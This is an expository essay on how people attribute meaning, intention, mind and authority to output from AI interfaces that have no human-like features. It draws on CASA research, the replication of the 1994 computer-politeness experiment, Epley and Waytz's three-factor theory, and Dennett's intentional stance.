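# Non-anthropomorphic AI interfaces and how users attribute meaning to machine output

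## What people attribute to machine output, and how it is measured

A non-anthropomorphic AI interface does not present an AI system as a person. It has no name, face or voice, its output does not use "I" or claim feelings, and often there is no conversation. Search results, autocomplete and risk scores are examples that reached the public long before chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have studied how people interpret machine output since the 1960s, when users of the simple chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding. Interest has grown with large language models, the text-generating systems behind current chatbots. People find intention, personal relevance and authority in output even when nothing on the screen resembles a person. Sometimes they are right to, since much of what AI systems now produce is correct and useful.

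Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. She reads: "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some blood pressure medicines less effective. Ask a pharmacist or doctor before combining them." She might see this advice in any of five places. A search engine shows it as a snippet above the links. A notes app suggests it in grey as the continuation of a line she has begun to type. A pharmacy website prints it under a score labelled "Interaction risk: 7 out of 10, high". A chat window with no name gives it as a reply. An assistant called Clara, shown with a photograph, gives it after "Hi, I'm Clara". The advice is the same each time, apart from the pharmacy's score, but she may interpret it differently depending on where it appears.

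An attribution here is anything a user takes the output to have or show. Users can make at least five kinds, each correct under different conditions.

| Attribution | What she takes to be so | When she is right |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The sentences state something about ibuprofen | The words have a meaning that she or others could check |
| Relevance | The sentences apply to her | Her tablets and her health are among the cases they cover |
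| Intention | Someone meant to tell people this | A person wrote or approved the wording in order to inform |
| Mind | Something understood her question | The system has the mental capacity she credits it with |
| Authority | She should act on the sentences | The source is reliable enough on this kind of question |

Someone at a hospital or health service usually wrote the page behind the snippet, so she is right that someone meant it, though not for her in particular. The autocomplete text may feel personal because it continues her own sentence, although the software had only half a line to go on. If that feeling comes mainly from her own worry, it is projection. The score may carry the most authority and suggest the least mind. Psychologists use the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine's output is objective and free of human bias. Clara's photograph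 and use of "I" may leave her feeling understood. According to the theory of computers as social actors (CASA), people automatically apply social rules to such cues even though they know they are dealing with a machine. These are guesses about one imagined reader, and only experiments can settle which attributions each interface leads real users to make.

### Human-like design and human-like attribution

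Anthropomorphism is when users attribute human traits, such as intentions, feelings or understanding, to something that is not human. Anthropomorphic design means deliberately giving a product human-like features, such as a name, a face, a voice, first-person wording or turn-taking. Many writers use one word for both. In *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, Bhatti and Robert (2023) trace this habit to professional perspective, because engineers tend to mean the features they build in, while psychologists tend to mean a process in the observer. Bhatti and Robert want researchers to keep the two apart, partly because people can come to see a robot as more or less human over time even if its design stays fixed.

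A system can have few human-like design features and still receive strong attributions. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw a plain line such as "ChatGPT's choice: Germany", with no face, "I" or explanation, and could change their answer. When the line contradicted their first answer, they switched 58.3 percent of the time. In a separate part of the study, 57 percent allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. The interface was not completely impersonal, since it used the product's name and the instructions introduced ChatGPT as a chatbot. Many participants had also used chatbots before and presumably already had opinions about them, which is a reason to doubt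 that a designer can remove an attribution just by removing human-like features from the interface.

### How a language model produces text, and why the text can be right

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where every term also depends on the user's question. After "Ibuprofen can raise blood", nearly all the probability falls on "pressure", while after "Ask a" the words "pharmacist" and "doctor" might share it. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers until the model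 predicts very large amounts of text well, then adjust them further toward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Random draws can produce a true sentence because people wrote much of the training text to describe the world, and a model that predicts this text well picks up many of the world's regularities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behavior changed when the researchers altered that representation.

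Asking a language model the same question repeatedly shows the role of chance in its answers. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, a puzzle about which of three girls from different families has an older brother. Clarissa is a youngest child and has a brother, Keira has a brother but is the eldest, and Olive is a youngest child and has a sister. In one set of ten answers, two opened with the correct name, Clarissa, and eight with Keira. Current models seldom fail a puzzle this easy, but they produce answers by the same kind of random sampling, and a person who sees a single fluent reply cannot tell from it how much other replies would have varied.

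Attributing meaning to machine output is not an error by definition. The woman with the bad back is right that her two sentences have content and that the content is true, whichever screen she reads them on. It is harder to say whether anybody *meant* them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) compares chatbot text with form letters from a bank and signs at a rail station. Engineers design those older systems to put given data into words faithfully, and the conventional explanation is that this design gives the words their meaning. Nobody at an AI company decided what the model would output about ibuprofen, so chatbot text cannot get its meaning from designers' intentions in the same transparent way, though the paper's title still describes the output as meaningful.

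Some linguists would disagree with that. Freire and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which a clever octopus learns to predict the messages between two stranded people and then impersonates one of them. The imitation fails once a good reply depends on circumstances the octopus cannot observe. Bender and Koller conclude that exposure to linguistic form alone gives no access to meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and communicative intentions. Freire and colleagues point out that this conclusion does not follow under theories that place a word's meaning in its relations to other words. The dispute matters a great deal for attributions of intention and mind, but much less for the practical question about ibuprofen, because text can be accurate without any understanding behind it, as a printed train timetable can.

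### Questionnaires about robots, people and minds

The best-known instrument, the Godspeed series, comes from robotics. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, assembled its five short questionnaires so that robot builders could compare their machines. People mark their impression on five-point scales between opposite words. The anthropomorphism questionnaire has five pairs: fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike, and moving rigidly/moving elegantly. A separate questionnaire covers perceived intelligence, with pairs such as ignorant/knowledgeable and foolish/sensible.

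Answers to the anthropomorphism pairs are consistent with one another. In the studies that Bartneck and colleagues report, Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises toward 1 as answers to different items move together, was between 0.86 and 0.93, above the recommended minimum of 0.7. But consistent answers don't show that the pairs measure anthropomorphism. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot research, gives the series a quality rating of 23 percent in its entry *Godspeed scale* (2024), which records neither a factor analysis (a check on which items belong together) nor a test of validity. Bartneck and colleagues themselves note that people answer only after the encounter and may choose the socially acceptable reply. They add that the scores are useful only for comparison, because there is no ground truth for how anthropomorphic a robot is. They also expected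 a repeat in twenty years to give different results, and seventeen of those years have passed.

Some items also do not suit text interfaces. The pair about movement does not apply to a chat reply, and Swoopes and colleagues used only the other four. *Empathic Prompting* (2025), a small study of a chatbot, dropped the anthropomorphism and animacy parts as less pertinent to a conversational AI without a body. Averaging is also a problem, because a reader who finds the prose perfectly natural but is certain that nothing conscious produced it scores near the middle of the scale, as does a reader who is unsure about everything.

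The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) measures a person's general tendency to anthropomorphize. Its 15 items include "To what extent does the average computer have a mind of its own?" and "To what extent does the average mountain have free will?", each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) lists the scale with a rating of 69 percent. Researchers can add 15 control items on functional features, such as how lethargic the average camera is, an example given in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*. These help separate people who tend to see minds in things from people who tend to give high ratings. According to *Who Sees Human?*, which introduced the scale, scores predict how much moral concern people have for an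 agent and how much responsibility and trust they give it.

IDAQ scores only weakly predict how people see a particular machine. In *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”*, a study of robots as pets, they accounted for about 6.2 percent of the variance in how alive people found the robots. A respondent who rates a mountain's free will at zero may only have thought the question silly. The IDAQ can still explain why an experiment did or didn't find an effect. Participants in the study by Swoopes and colleagues, for example, had low scores on average, which left little anthropomorphism for any redesign to reduce.

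Ratings of agency and experience come closer to measuring the attribution of a mind. Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) reports on 2,399 completed online surveys, in each of which people compared 13 characters, two at a time, on one mental capacity or personal judgment. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot, Kismet. Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) gives the full wording for the 18 capacities, such as which character is more capable of "feeling hungry" or of "making plans and working toward goal". The capacities fell into two factors. Experience, the capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain and eight others, and agency, the capacity to plan and act, covered self-control, memory, planning and four others. Agency correlated with judgments that a character deserved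 punishment (0.82), and experience with reluctance to harm the character (0.85).

Later studies use direct ratings instead of comparisons. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), users rate on a seven-point scale whether "My AI companion is capable of feeling hungry" and whether it "remembers things". Colombatto and colleagues used ratings from 1 to 100 for 20 capacities. ChatGPT averaged 59.39 on the capacities they grouped as intelligence and 12.25 on those they grouped as experience, a difference that a single score for "mind" would have hidden.

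The weakness of these ratings is that "memory" and "communication" are also ordinary words for what computers do. A user can rate ChatGPT high on both without believing it has a mind, just as someone can say that a phone has a good memory. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that how language models are presented to people changes which mental capacities they attribute to the models. A high rating after a session with a chatbot may therefore partly reflect advertising.

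### What people do with the output

*Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* notes that most empirical work on anthropomorphism relies on people's explicit reports. These reports can differ from how people behave. Bartneck and colleagues themselves considered observed behavior more reliable, though they granted that it doesn't reveal every inner state. For authority, the obvious behavior to measure is whether people follow advice. In the country task of Colombatto and colleagues, people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more general trust in its advice (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more. The correlation between attributed consciousness and switching answers was slightly negative, at −0.10, while ratings of intelligence correlated strongly with switching. Measuring only reported trust would have wrongly suggested that people who attributed more consciousness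 to ChatGPT relied on its advice more.

People may switch to the advised answer because they think the source is an expert, or because they were guessing anyway. A high rate of switching also doesn't show that they deferred too much. Participants in this experiment believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and it is quite reasonable to defer to a language model on a question like the population of Colombia. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62.48 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the people receiving it (62.70 percent), so switching neither helped nor hurt them on average.

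To detect overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, experimenters have to vary the output's accuracy and compare the results. This design can show both what people attribute to the system and whether they are right. Shaw and Nave used it in three experiments with 1,372 people, which Freire and colleagues summarize. Participants could consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems. Accurate advice improved their scores, faulty advice lowered them below those of people with no assistant, and consulting the assistant raised confidence even when it led to wrong answers.

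### What a question about human-likeness leaves out

Some studies measure anthropomorphism with a single question. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) used a seven-point item from "completely machine-like" to "completely human-like", a type of measure that Bartneck and colleagues had called naive in 2009. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) kept ten ratings separate, including humanlike, competent, conscious, empathy and soul, because its researchers expected the answers to differ. Separate ratings are the better practice, but these ten describe the chatbot and don't measure whether users thought a given reply applied to them.

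More items of the same sort would not close the gap. The woman on the pharmacy website could give the score the most machinelike rating and obey it because it seems machinelike. A participant in the study by Swoopes and colleagues came close to this. After reading ten answers about who invented the lightbulb, the participant said the text was not human-like and compared it to Wikipedia, but also called the system "really knowledgeable". Judged by the machinelike/humanlike item alone, this participant would seem to attribute very little to the output. Trust questionnaires measure authority better; one that Swoopes and colleagues used includes the statement "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself." But no item in the Godspeed series, the IDAQ or the agency and experience ratings measures whether readers think the output fits their own case or that someone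 meant it. If a plainer interface lowers anthropomorphism scores, users may have stopped seeing a person in the machine but still believe everything else they did about its output.

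## The view that human-like cues trigger social responses automatically

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short silent film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened and shut like a door. The shapes had no faces or limbs, but their motion alone was enough to make viewers describe them as if they had motives. When asked to write down what had happened, nearly all the viewers told a story about characters who chased, fought and hid from one another.

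Heider and Simmel arranged the movements in their film so that one shape seemed to pursue or strike another. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, nevertheless cite the film as evidence that people find intentions even in dots that move at random. Viewers who reported a chase had noticed a pattern that was in the film, and they would have been wrong only if they believed that a triangle wanted something.

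Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, thought that people respond to computers and television in similar ways. In *The Media Equation* (1996), they offer an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of the 200,000 years they give for the existence of *Homo sapiens*, anything that behaved socially was a person and anything that seemed to come closer was coming closer, so people could safely respond at once without checking. They argue that screens arrived too recently for the brain to have adapted, so people still respond to a simulated person as they would to a real one. The book's title refers to the claim that media equal real life, and CASA is the part of that claim that deals with computers.

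On this account, "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". People can remind themselves that a frightening film is only a film, and the reminder works, but they lose track of the story while doing it. They also tend to stop reminding themselves when tired or busy with something else. Reeves and Nass add that very little is needed to set off a social response, because people treat doubtful cases as human. They report that everyone they tested responded this way, including technology experts.

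E. J. Lee's experiment on flattery, published in 2010, gives some support to the idea that disbelief takes effort. People liked a flattering computer more than one that made generic comments, but they became suspicious of its claims and rejected its answers more often. When they had to do a second task at the same time, the suspicion disappeared.

Reeves and Nass distinguish these automatic social responses from anthropomorphism, which they define as the mistaken belief that an object is human and consider rare. Nass (1992), in the talk *Computers Are Social Actors*, had earlier described the same kind of behavior as anthropomorphism. Under the later distinction, someone who is polite to a computer could still give it the lowest score on every questionnaire about minds. People also cannot report a response they don't know they are having, so Reeves and Nass wanted experiments that would detect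 such responses in people's behavior.

### The politeness experiment

People usually evaluate someone more kindly when that person asks for the evaluation than when someone else does. In an experiment published in 1994, Nass, Steuer and Tauber tested whether people treat computers the same way.

Each participant used a computer that acted as a tutor. It displayed 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on the first date, and participants indicated how much they already knew about each one. They believed that their answers determined which facts came next, but everyone received the same facts in the same order. They then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. Finally, the computer went through the test and displayed praise for its own teaching, such as "Therefore, this computer performed extremely well." It told all participants that they had got the same eight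 questions right.

The screen showed no picture and the computer had no voice. The text used "this computer" instead of "I", addressed the participant as "you", and never mentioned emotions. Participants then rated the session on a list of adjectives that included competent, friendly and fair, some on the computer that had taught them and others on an identical one. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) reports that the combined rating averaged 5.6 on the tutoring computer and 4.5 on the other. Heyselaar describes about ten people in each condition and a second computer in the next room, while Reeves and Nass describe a version with 22 people and a second computer across the room.

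Ratings on the tutoring computer also varied less from person to person. Reeves and Nass had predicted this, since polite answers are more alike than honest ones. They report the same pattern when the comparison group filled in a paper questionnaire, and again when the computers spoke aloud, though the voices made people no more polite than text did.

Participants insisted afterwards that they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer, which Reeves and Nass took as a sign that the response was unconscious. They also considered whether people were being polite to the programmer, which would be reasonable, but rejected the idea partly because no participant reported thinking of one. That reason is a little awkward, because they had not trusted what participants said about politeness. A better argument is that participants who used two computers assumed that one programmer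 had written the software for both, so politeness toward that person should have raised the ratings on either machine.

This interface had no name, face, voice or "I", but it still gave social cues because it taught, tested and graded people, and praised itself. Self-praise is a social act, and the experimenters included it on purpose to make clear which answer was polite. Nass had already reported in his 1992 talk that people apply to computers the rule that praise of others is more valid than praise of self. The experiment is therefore evidence that a machine can draw a social response without looking or sounding like a person. It doesn't show what people do with a search snippet or a risk score that makes no claim about its own merits.

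The participants could be polite to the machine without holding any false belief about it. But their politeness made their evaluations less informative about the tutoring than honest ones would have been.

### The replication and three ways to explain it

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people recruited through Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original script and the self-praise, and did not find the difference again.

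| | Rated on the tutoring computer | Rated on a different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, 1994 experiment | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Average rating, 2022 replication | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings, 1994 experiment | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Spread of ratings, 2022 replication | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Perhaps the original result was a fluke. With ten people per condition, a difference is statistically significant only if it reaches about 0.94 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Heyselaar's figures imply that the original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations. Her own sample was large enough for her result to make a true effect above roughly 0.3 unlikely, at least for people like her participants. If the true effect had always been 0.3, any significant result from an experiment as small as the original would have exaggerated it at least threefold.

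Still, sampling error would rarely turn 0.3 into 1.6, and the Stanford researchers found politeness more than once. Results from outside their laboratory are mixed. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) lists a 2018 experiment on politeness to smartphones among the successes. It lists Chiasson (2004), who tested praise, team formation and politeness with children, among researchers who challenged the theory or found that it holds only under some conditions.

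Heyselaar's explanation is that the novelty wore off. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for e-mail and word processing, and a machine that taught them and commented on its own performance would have surprised them. Heyselaar points to robot tutors whose advantage over ordinary teaching shrank after three weeks, and to a chatbot that people found less likable with each conversation. If novelty is the cause, people will stop responding socially to today's chatbots too, possibly within a generation.

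Nobody has defined novelty independently of the results. Heyselaar counts a robot that asked for help in 2016 as novel and robots in a 2021 experiment as no longer novel, though few people can have got used to robots in those five years. Smartphones were already familiar in 2018. Lombard and Xu cite an experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which people with more computer experience responded more warmly to a computer's flattery. The evidence better supports a more moderate version of the idea, in which responses weaken with familiarity but don't vanish. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a near-replication of an earlier chatbot experiment, reports that human-like wording still increases social presence, the feeling of being in contact with someone, though the effects were generally smaller than in the earlier experiment.

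Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers are connected. A participant might suspect that the first machine could see what they typed on the second, and so be polite on both. The ratings fit this explanation surprisingly well. If people had simply stopped being polite to computers, both groups would probably have rated the tutor about as low as the people in the original experiment who used a different computer. Instead, both gave it 5.7, close to the original polite score, and the spread of their ratings was also nearer to the polite value. I would not rely on this comparison, because Dutch students in 2022 may just have liked the tutor more than Stanford students did in the 1990s.

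The paper questionnaire from the original experiment would have helped here, since no computer can read an answer on paper while someone is writing it. Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness. Her result is strong evidence against the claim that this experiment works on everyone at any time, but without the paper questionnaire it can't show whether people have stopped being polite to computers.

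### Scripts learned from machines

CASA's defenders had begun to revise the theory before the replication. Gambino and colleagues build on the idea of a script, a stored sense of how a familiar kind of encounter goes, such as ordering a beer in a bar. In the original theory, people mindlessly apply scripts for dealing with humans to computers, without noticing signs that the scripts don't fit. Gambino and colleagues propose that decades of contact with machines have given people scripts for machines as well, which they follow just as mindlessly. For example, someone who types three keywords into a chat window without a greeting probably hasn't considered whether the software calls for one.

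This could explain the null result while preserving the theory's claim that the responses are automatic. Students in 2022 had rated many apps and deliveries, and a feedback form may have triggered their habit of rating products. The explanation would also fit the finding by Lazebnik and colleagues, which *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites, that politeness declines faster over an interaction with AI than over one between people. But a theory that allows both human scripts and machine scripts is compatible with almost any result unless researchers specify beforehand which script a situation will trigger. Gambino and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to identify the scripts.

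They also mention a rival explanation for failed experiments, in which participants notice they are dealing with a machine and deliberately treat it as one. Experimenters could distinguish this mindful response from a habitual machine script by using Lee's method of giving people a second task. The task should bring politeness back if participants were making an effort to suppress it, but change nothing if they were following a habit. Heyselaar's participants had no second task.

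Lombard and Xu revise this view differently, by ranking the cues. They call a face, eye gaze, gesture, a human-sounding voice and a human-like or animal-like shape primary cues, each sufficient to make a machine seem like a social actor. Language and motion are secondary cues, which are not sufficient alone. In their account, people respond mindlessly when strong cues are plentiful, but a strong social response to few, weak cues must come from deliberate imagination, as when a driver names a beloved car.

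The ranking fits badly with the politeness experiment, where text on a screen produced a response that participants denied having. Lombard and Xu can reply that the tutor was interactive, which should be enough to trigger social responses. But it is hard to see what result would count against their theory. They also hold that every media technology has some potential to draw out a social response, and that a failure to treat machines as humans need not contradict the theory, because people treat friends and strangers differently too.

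Other experiments contradict the claim that people treat machines and humans alike. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had people hold a structured text conversation with a computer program, and those who believed they were talking to a person put more effort into the relationship. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that AI-written text created more closeness than text from humans, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. If people responded only to cues in the text, the label should have made no difference. These results are still compatible with a weaker claim, that some social response is automatic and that knowing the source is a machine reduces it.

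Much recent work that uses CASA doesn't test even the weaker claim. In *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) analyzed questionnaires in which 501 Chinese students rated their own anxiety, their trust in AI and how intelligent they found it. They concluded that the study validates the theory for socially anxious students. But correlations among such ratings are little evidence of automatic responses, and Reeves and Nass had warned in 1996 that a survey could not verify the media equation. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out a different limit of Reeves and Nass's own experiments, which typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots adapt to a user over many sessions.

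### Predictions for an interface without the cues

The versions of the theory differ on how removing human-like features would affect users' responses. For Reeves and Nass, a name, a photograph or a voice adds little once a machine produces words and takes turns. The woman asking about ibuprofen should therefore be about as polite to the nameless chat window as to Clara. Lombard and Xu would expect her to respond more strongly to Clara, because the photograph shows a face.

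According to Gambino and colleagues, users respond socially to a machine only if it gives enough cues and they take it to be the source of the message, not just a channel for somebody else's. They admit that nobody can say in general how many cues are enough. The condition about the source is more useful. A search engine that displays a sentence from a hospital's website is a channel, so the theory gives no reason to expect politeness toward it. The pharmacy's risk score comes from the machine but has hardly any cues, and the autocomplete text is hard to classify.

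If people learn scripts from using machines, that would also explain why earlier experience with chatbots may limit how much a plainer interface can change their responses. Two people could respond quite differently to the same bare screen, depending on what they had used before.

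## The view that people imagine a mind in order to predict the machine

Heider's explanation of why viewers told stories about his triangles did not depend on social cues. He wrote that as long as viewers see only movements, the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items". Imagining motives gives them a reason for each movement. Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, treats this as an early version of the view that people imagine minds because doing so helps them explain and predict behavior. If that is right, how much mind people see in a machine should depend on how much they need an explanation, and two people looking at the same bare screen could see quite different amounts.

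### Three causes of anthropomorphism

This idea is part of the three-factor theory that the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007 to explain what makes anthropomorphism rise and fall. Waytz argues that people see minds in things only when something triggers the habit. He therefore thinks David Hume overstated the case in describing a universal tendency to think of all beings as like ourselves.

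The first factor is what people already know. They know a lot about being a person, so this knowledge comes to mind first when they reason about something unfamiliar, and they rely on it unless they have something better. Young children in cities, for example, tend to reason about animals as if they were people until they learn some biology. The knowledge comes to mind more easily when the unfamiliar thing has human features. In Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, Epley calls this part of the theory automatic and lists eyes and a voice among the triggers, which is close to Reeves and Nass's view.

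The other two factors are motives. Effectance motivation is the wish to predict and control what happens around us, and sociality motivation is the wish for company. Both vary between people and within the same person from day to day.

The theory's predictions are easiest to see for a plain, opaque tool such as the pharmacy's "Interaction risk: 7 out of 10, high". Its predictions are mixed on the first factor. A number has nothing human about it, so it should bring little knowledge of people to mind, but the woman doesn't know how the software calculates the score and has nothing better to reason with. A chat window should bring more knowledge of people to mind, even without a name or face. As *LLMorphism* (2026) points out, for most of history only people produced open-ended, meaningful language, so a fluent reply may be enough to suggest a speaker.

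On this view, people are more likely to imagine a mind in a program when they want to predict its output and can't. If a program gives a user with back pain a score of 7 for her tablets every time, she has nothing to explain. If it gives the same tablets 7 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday, and her back still hurts, she has a reason to wonder why the score changed. She may begin to think that the program is being cautious or has changed its mind.

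The third factor should matter least here because a risk score offers little companionship, but it still predicts that a lonely person will see more mind in the score than someone with plenty of friends. Epley and three colleagues tested the general claim in 2008, in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction*. Chronically lonely people, and people the researchers had made to feel lonely, were more likely to anthropomorphize things such as gadgets and animals. Further results suggested that bad moods in general did not have this effect.

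### Experiments with erratic machines

Most of the evidence on unpredictable machines comes from Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*. They first asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and how much those computers seemed to have minds. People whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to think of them as having minds. This result proves little by itself, because someone who already thinks of a computer as stubborn may also remember its failures better.

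In three further studies, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than to those that behaved predictably. Brain regions that people use to think about other people's minds also became more active when participants considered the unpredictable ones. Epley told Chicago Booth that seeing a mind in such an object "may not be mere metaphor". But people use much the same regions when they read about characters in a novel. The activity suggests that participants were reasoning about motives, but it does not show whether they believed the machines had any.

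Another difficulty is that a gadget that moves without warning looks more alive, whether or not anyone wants to explain it. The fifth study avoids this problem. Participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers paid some of them, chosen at random, to predict what it would do. The paid participants anthropomorphized the robot more. Since the payment changed their motivation to predict the robot but not its behavior, this is the best evidence that wanting to predict it matters. The size of the effects would matter to a designer, but Waytz's chapter reports only their direction.

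Barrett and Johnson found a similar pattern with marbles moved by an electromagnet. People who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those without control did so significantly more often. Morewedge had people play money games against an unknown opponent. After losses or unfair offers, they were more likely to think the opponent was an intentional agent and not a computer. If the same holds for screens, people should be more likely to see an intention behind a score of 9 for a painkiller they badly want than behind a score of 1.

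On this view, people may be more likely to attribute a mind to an erratic system without a face than to a predictable one with a face. Suppose Clara gives the same advice every time, while a nameless text box approves ibuprofen on Monday and advises against it on Tuesday. A designer who replaced Clara with the text box would remove the photograph and the name but give users a new reason to imagine a mind. The experiments Waytz describes varied predictability but didn't compare its effect with that of a face or a voice, so they don't show which is stronger. Language models' answers do vary, though a user may notice this only after asking again. An erratic tool might also lose authority even as users attribute a mind to it, because they may stop following advice that keeps changing.

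A recent simulation agrees with the theory, though it is weak evidence about people. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had language models play both the users and the assistants in 23,400 conversations. When the simulated users' instructions described a wish to understand the assistant, the share of the users' messages that attributed a mind to it was 7.6 percentage points higher than for ordinary simulated users. For simulated users with unmet social needs, it was 10.2 points higher. The models may simply have acted out the characters they were given, and the results depended heavily on which model played the user. Yan and colleagues offer the results as hypotheses for studies with people.

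### When treating a machine as a believer is justified

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a reason why imagining a mind need not be a mistake. People can predict an object from physical laws, or from what its makers designed it to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven. Dennett added a third method, the intentional stance, in which a person treats the object as a rational agent and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. The person then predicts that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) gives the example of a bird that will fly away because it knows the cat is coming and is afraid.

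One of Dennett's examples was a chess program. Even its programmer will usually predict its next move better by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing the code. For Dennett, this predictive success justifies taking the intentional stance. He also held that a system whose behavior people can reliably predict this way has beliefs in the only sense that matters, with no further inner fact to discover. Many philosophers reject this second claim, but they can still use the method.

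The woman with the bad back could predict the nameless chat window's replies this way. She has mentioned her blood pressure tablets and now asks about a cold remedy. If she assumes the system knows about the tablets and wants to keep her safe, she will expect a warning about decongestants, which can raise blood pressure. A current chatbot will very probably give one. Her assumption would then have helped her predict the output correctly, whatever is going on inside the machine.

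The stance can also produce wrong predictions. A person who firmly believed one answer to the puzzle about the three girls would keep giving it, but GPT-4 switched between two names. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) discusses the sentence "I have learned a lot from this conversation". In the early-2024 systems it describes, any change in behavior that the sentence might refer to lasted only for that conversation. A user who read the sentence as if a person had said it would expect the lesson to carry over to the next conversation.

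Dennett's justification is weakest for the unpredictable machines that interest Waytz most. People see more mind in these machines, but the intentional stance is justified only if it makes them easier to predict. In another study from the 2010 paper, participants watched short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a humanoid robot and an alarm clock on wheels. They wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively. Afterwards they felt better able to understand and predict the two they had humanized. The study measured only this feeling, and Waytz leaves open whether anthropomorphism gives people real mastery or just an illusion of control. If a software fault made a score change erratically, a story about a cautious program would make users feel better informed without improving their predictions.

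### Belief, depiction and role play

Users may talk about a machine's wishes without believing that it has any. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says that people know a device is "just mindless machinery" but also think that it is intelligent and can think. Several researchers have tried to resolve this apparent contradiction.

Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, and Kerstin Fischer, a linguist, proposed in 2023 that people treat social robots as depictions of agents. Someone watching a puppet show sees cloth and wood, and also an angry character. The spectator can answer the puppet, and even feel sorry for it, without mistaking it for a living thing. Clark and Fischer argue that a person who chats with a robot similarly engages with the character it depicts, while knowing that the robot is a machine and that other people designed it and are responsible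 for it.

The account easily explains why someone might greet Clara without ever wondering whether she is lonely at night, but it fits the politeness experiment less well. Spectators at a puppet show will readily say they were playing along, whereas the participants who rated the tutoring computer insisted they would never be polite to a machine. Clark and Fischer could answer that people engage with depictions quickly and without reflection, as they do with films, but their account would then be hard to distinguish from one based on automatic social responses.

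A puppet also does nothing outside the play, while a chatbot can give real advice or book a real flight. And a depiction has to depict someone, but a risk score shows no character, and neither did Barrett and Johnson's marbles. The account therefore doesn't explain the attributions people make to plain, erratic objects.

In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, compares two uses of the word "thinks". Someone who says that the thermostat "thinks it's too cold in here" does not expect to discuss the weather with it, but someone who says that ChatGPT "thinks" a certain player is the Wimbledon champion does expect to be able to discuss tennis with it. The word has the same loose meaning in both remarks, but it is much easier to take literally when applied to a chatbot, because the chatbot largely meets the expectations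 the word raises.

Shanahan proposes describing the chatbot as playing a character who has beliefs. A trained model plays a helpful assistant and answers as if it believed its answers and had good reasons for them. Users can then keep using words such as "thinks" and "wants" to predict its output without assuming there is a mind behind the character. The comparison with an actor is loose, because the model doesn't start with a single character. At each point the text so far fits many possible characters, and each word the model randomly samples narrows them down. A user who regenerates a reply may get a different one.

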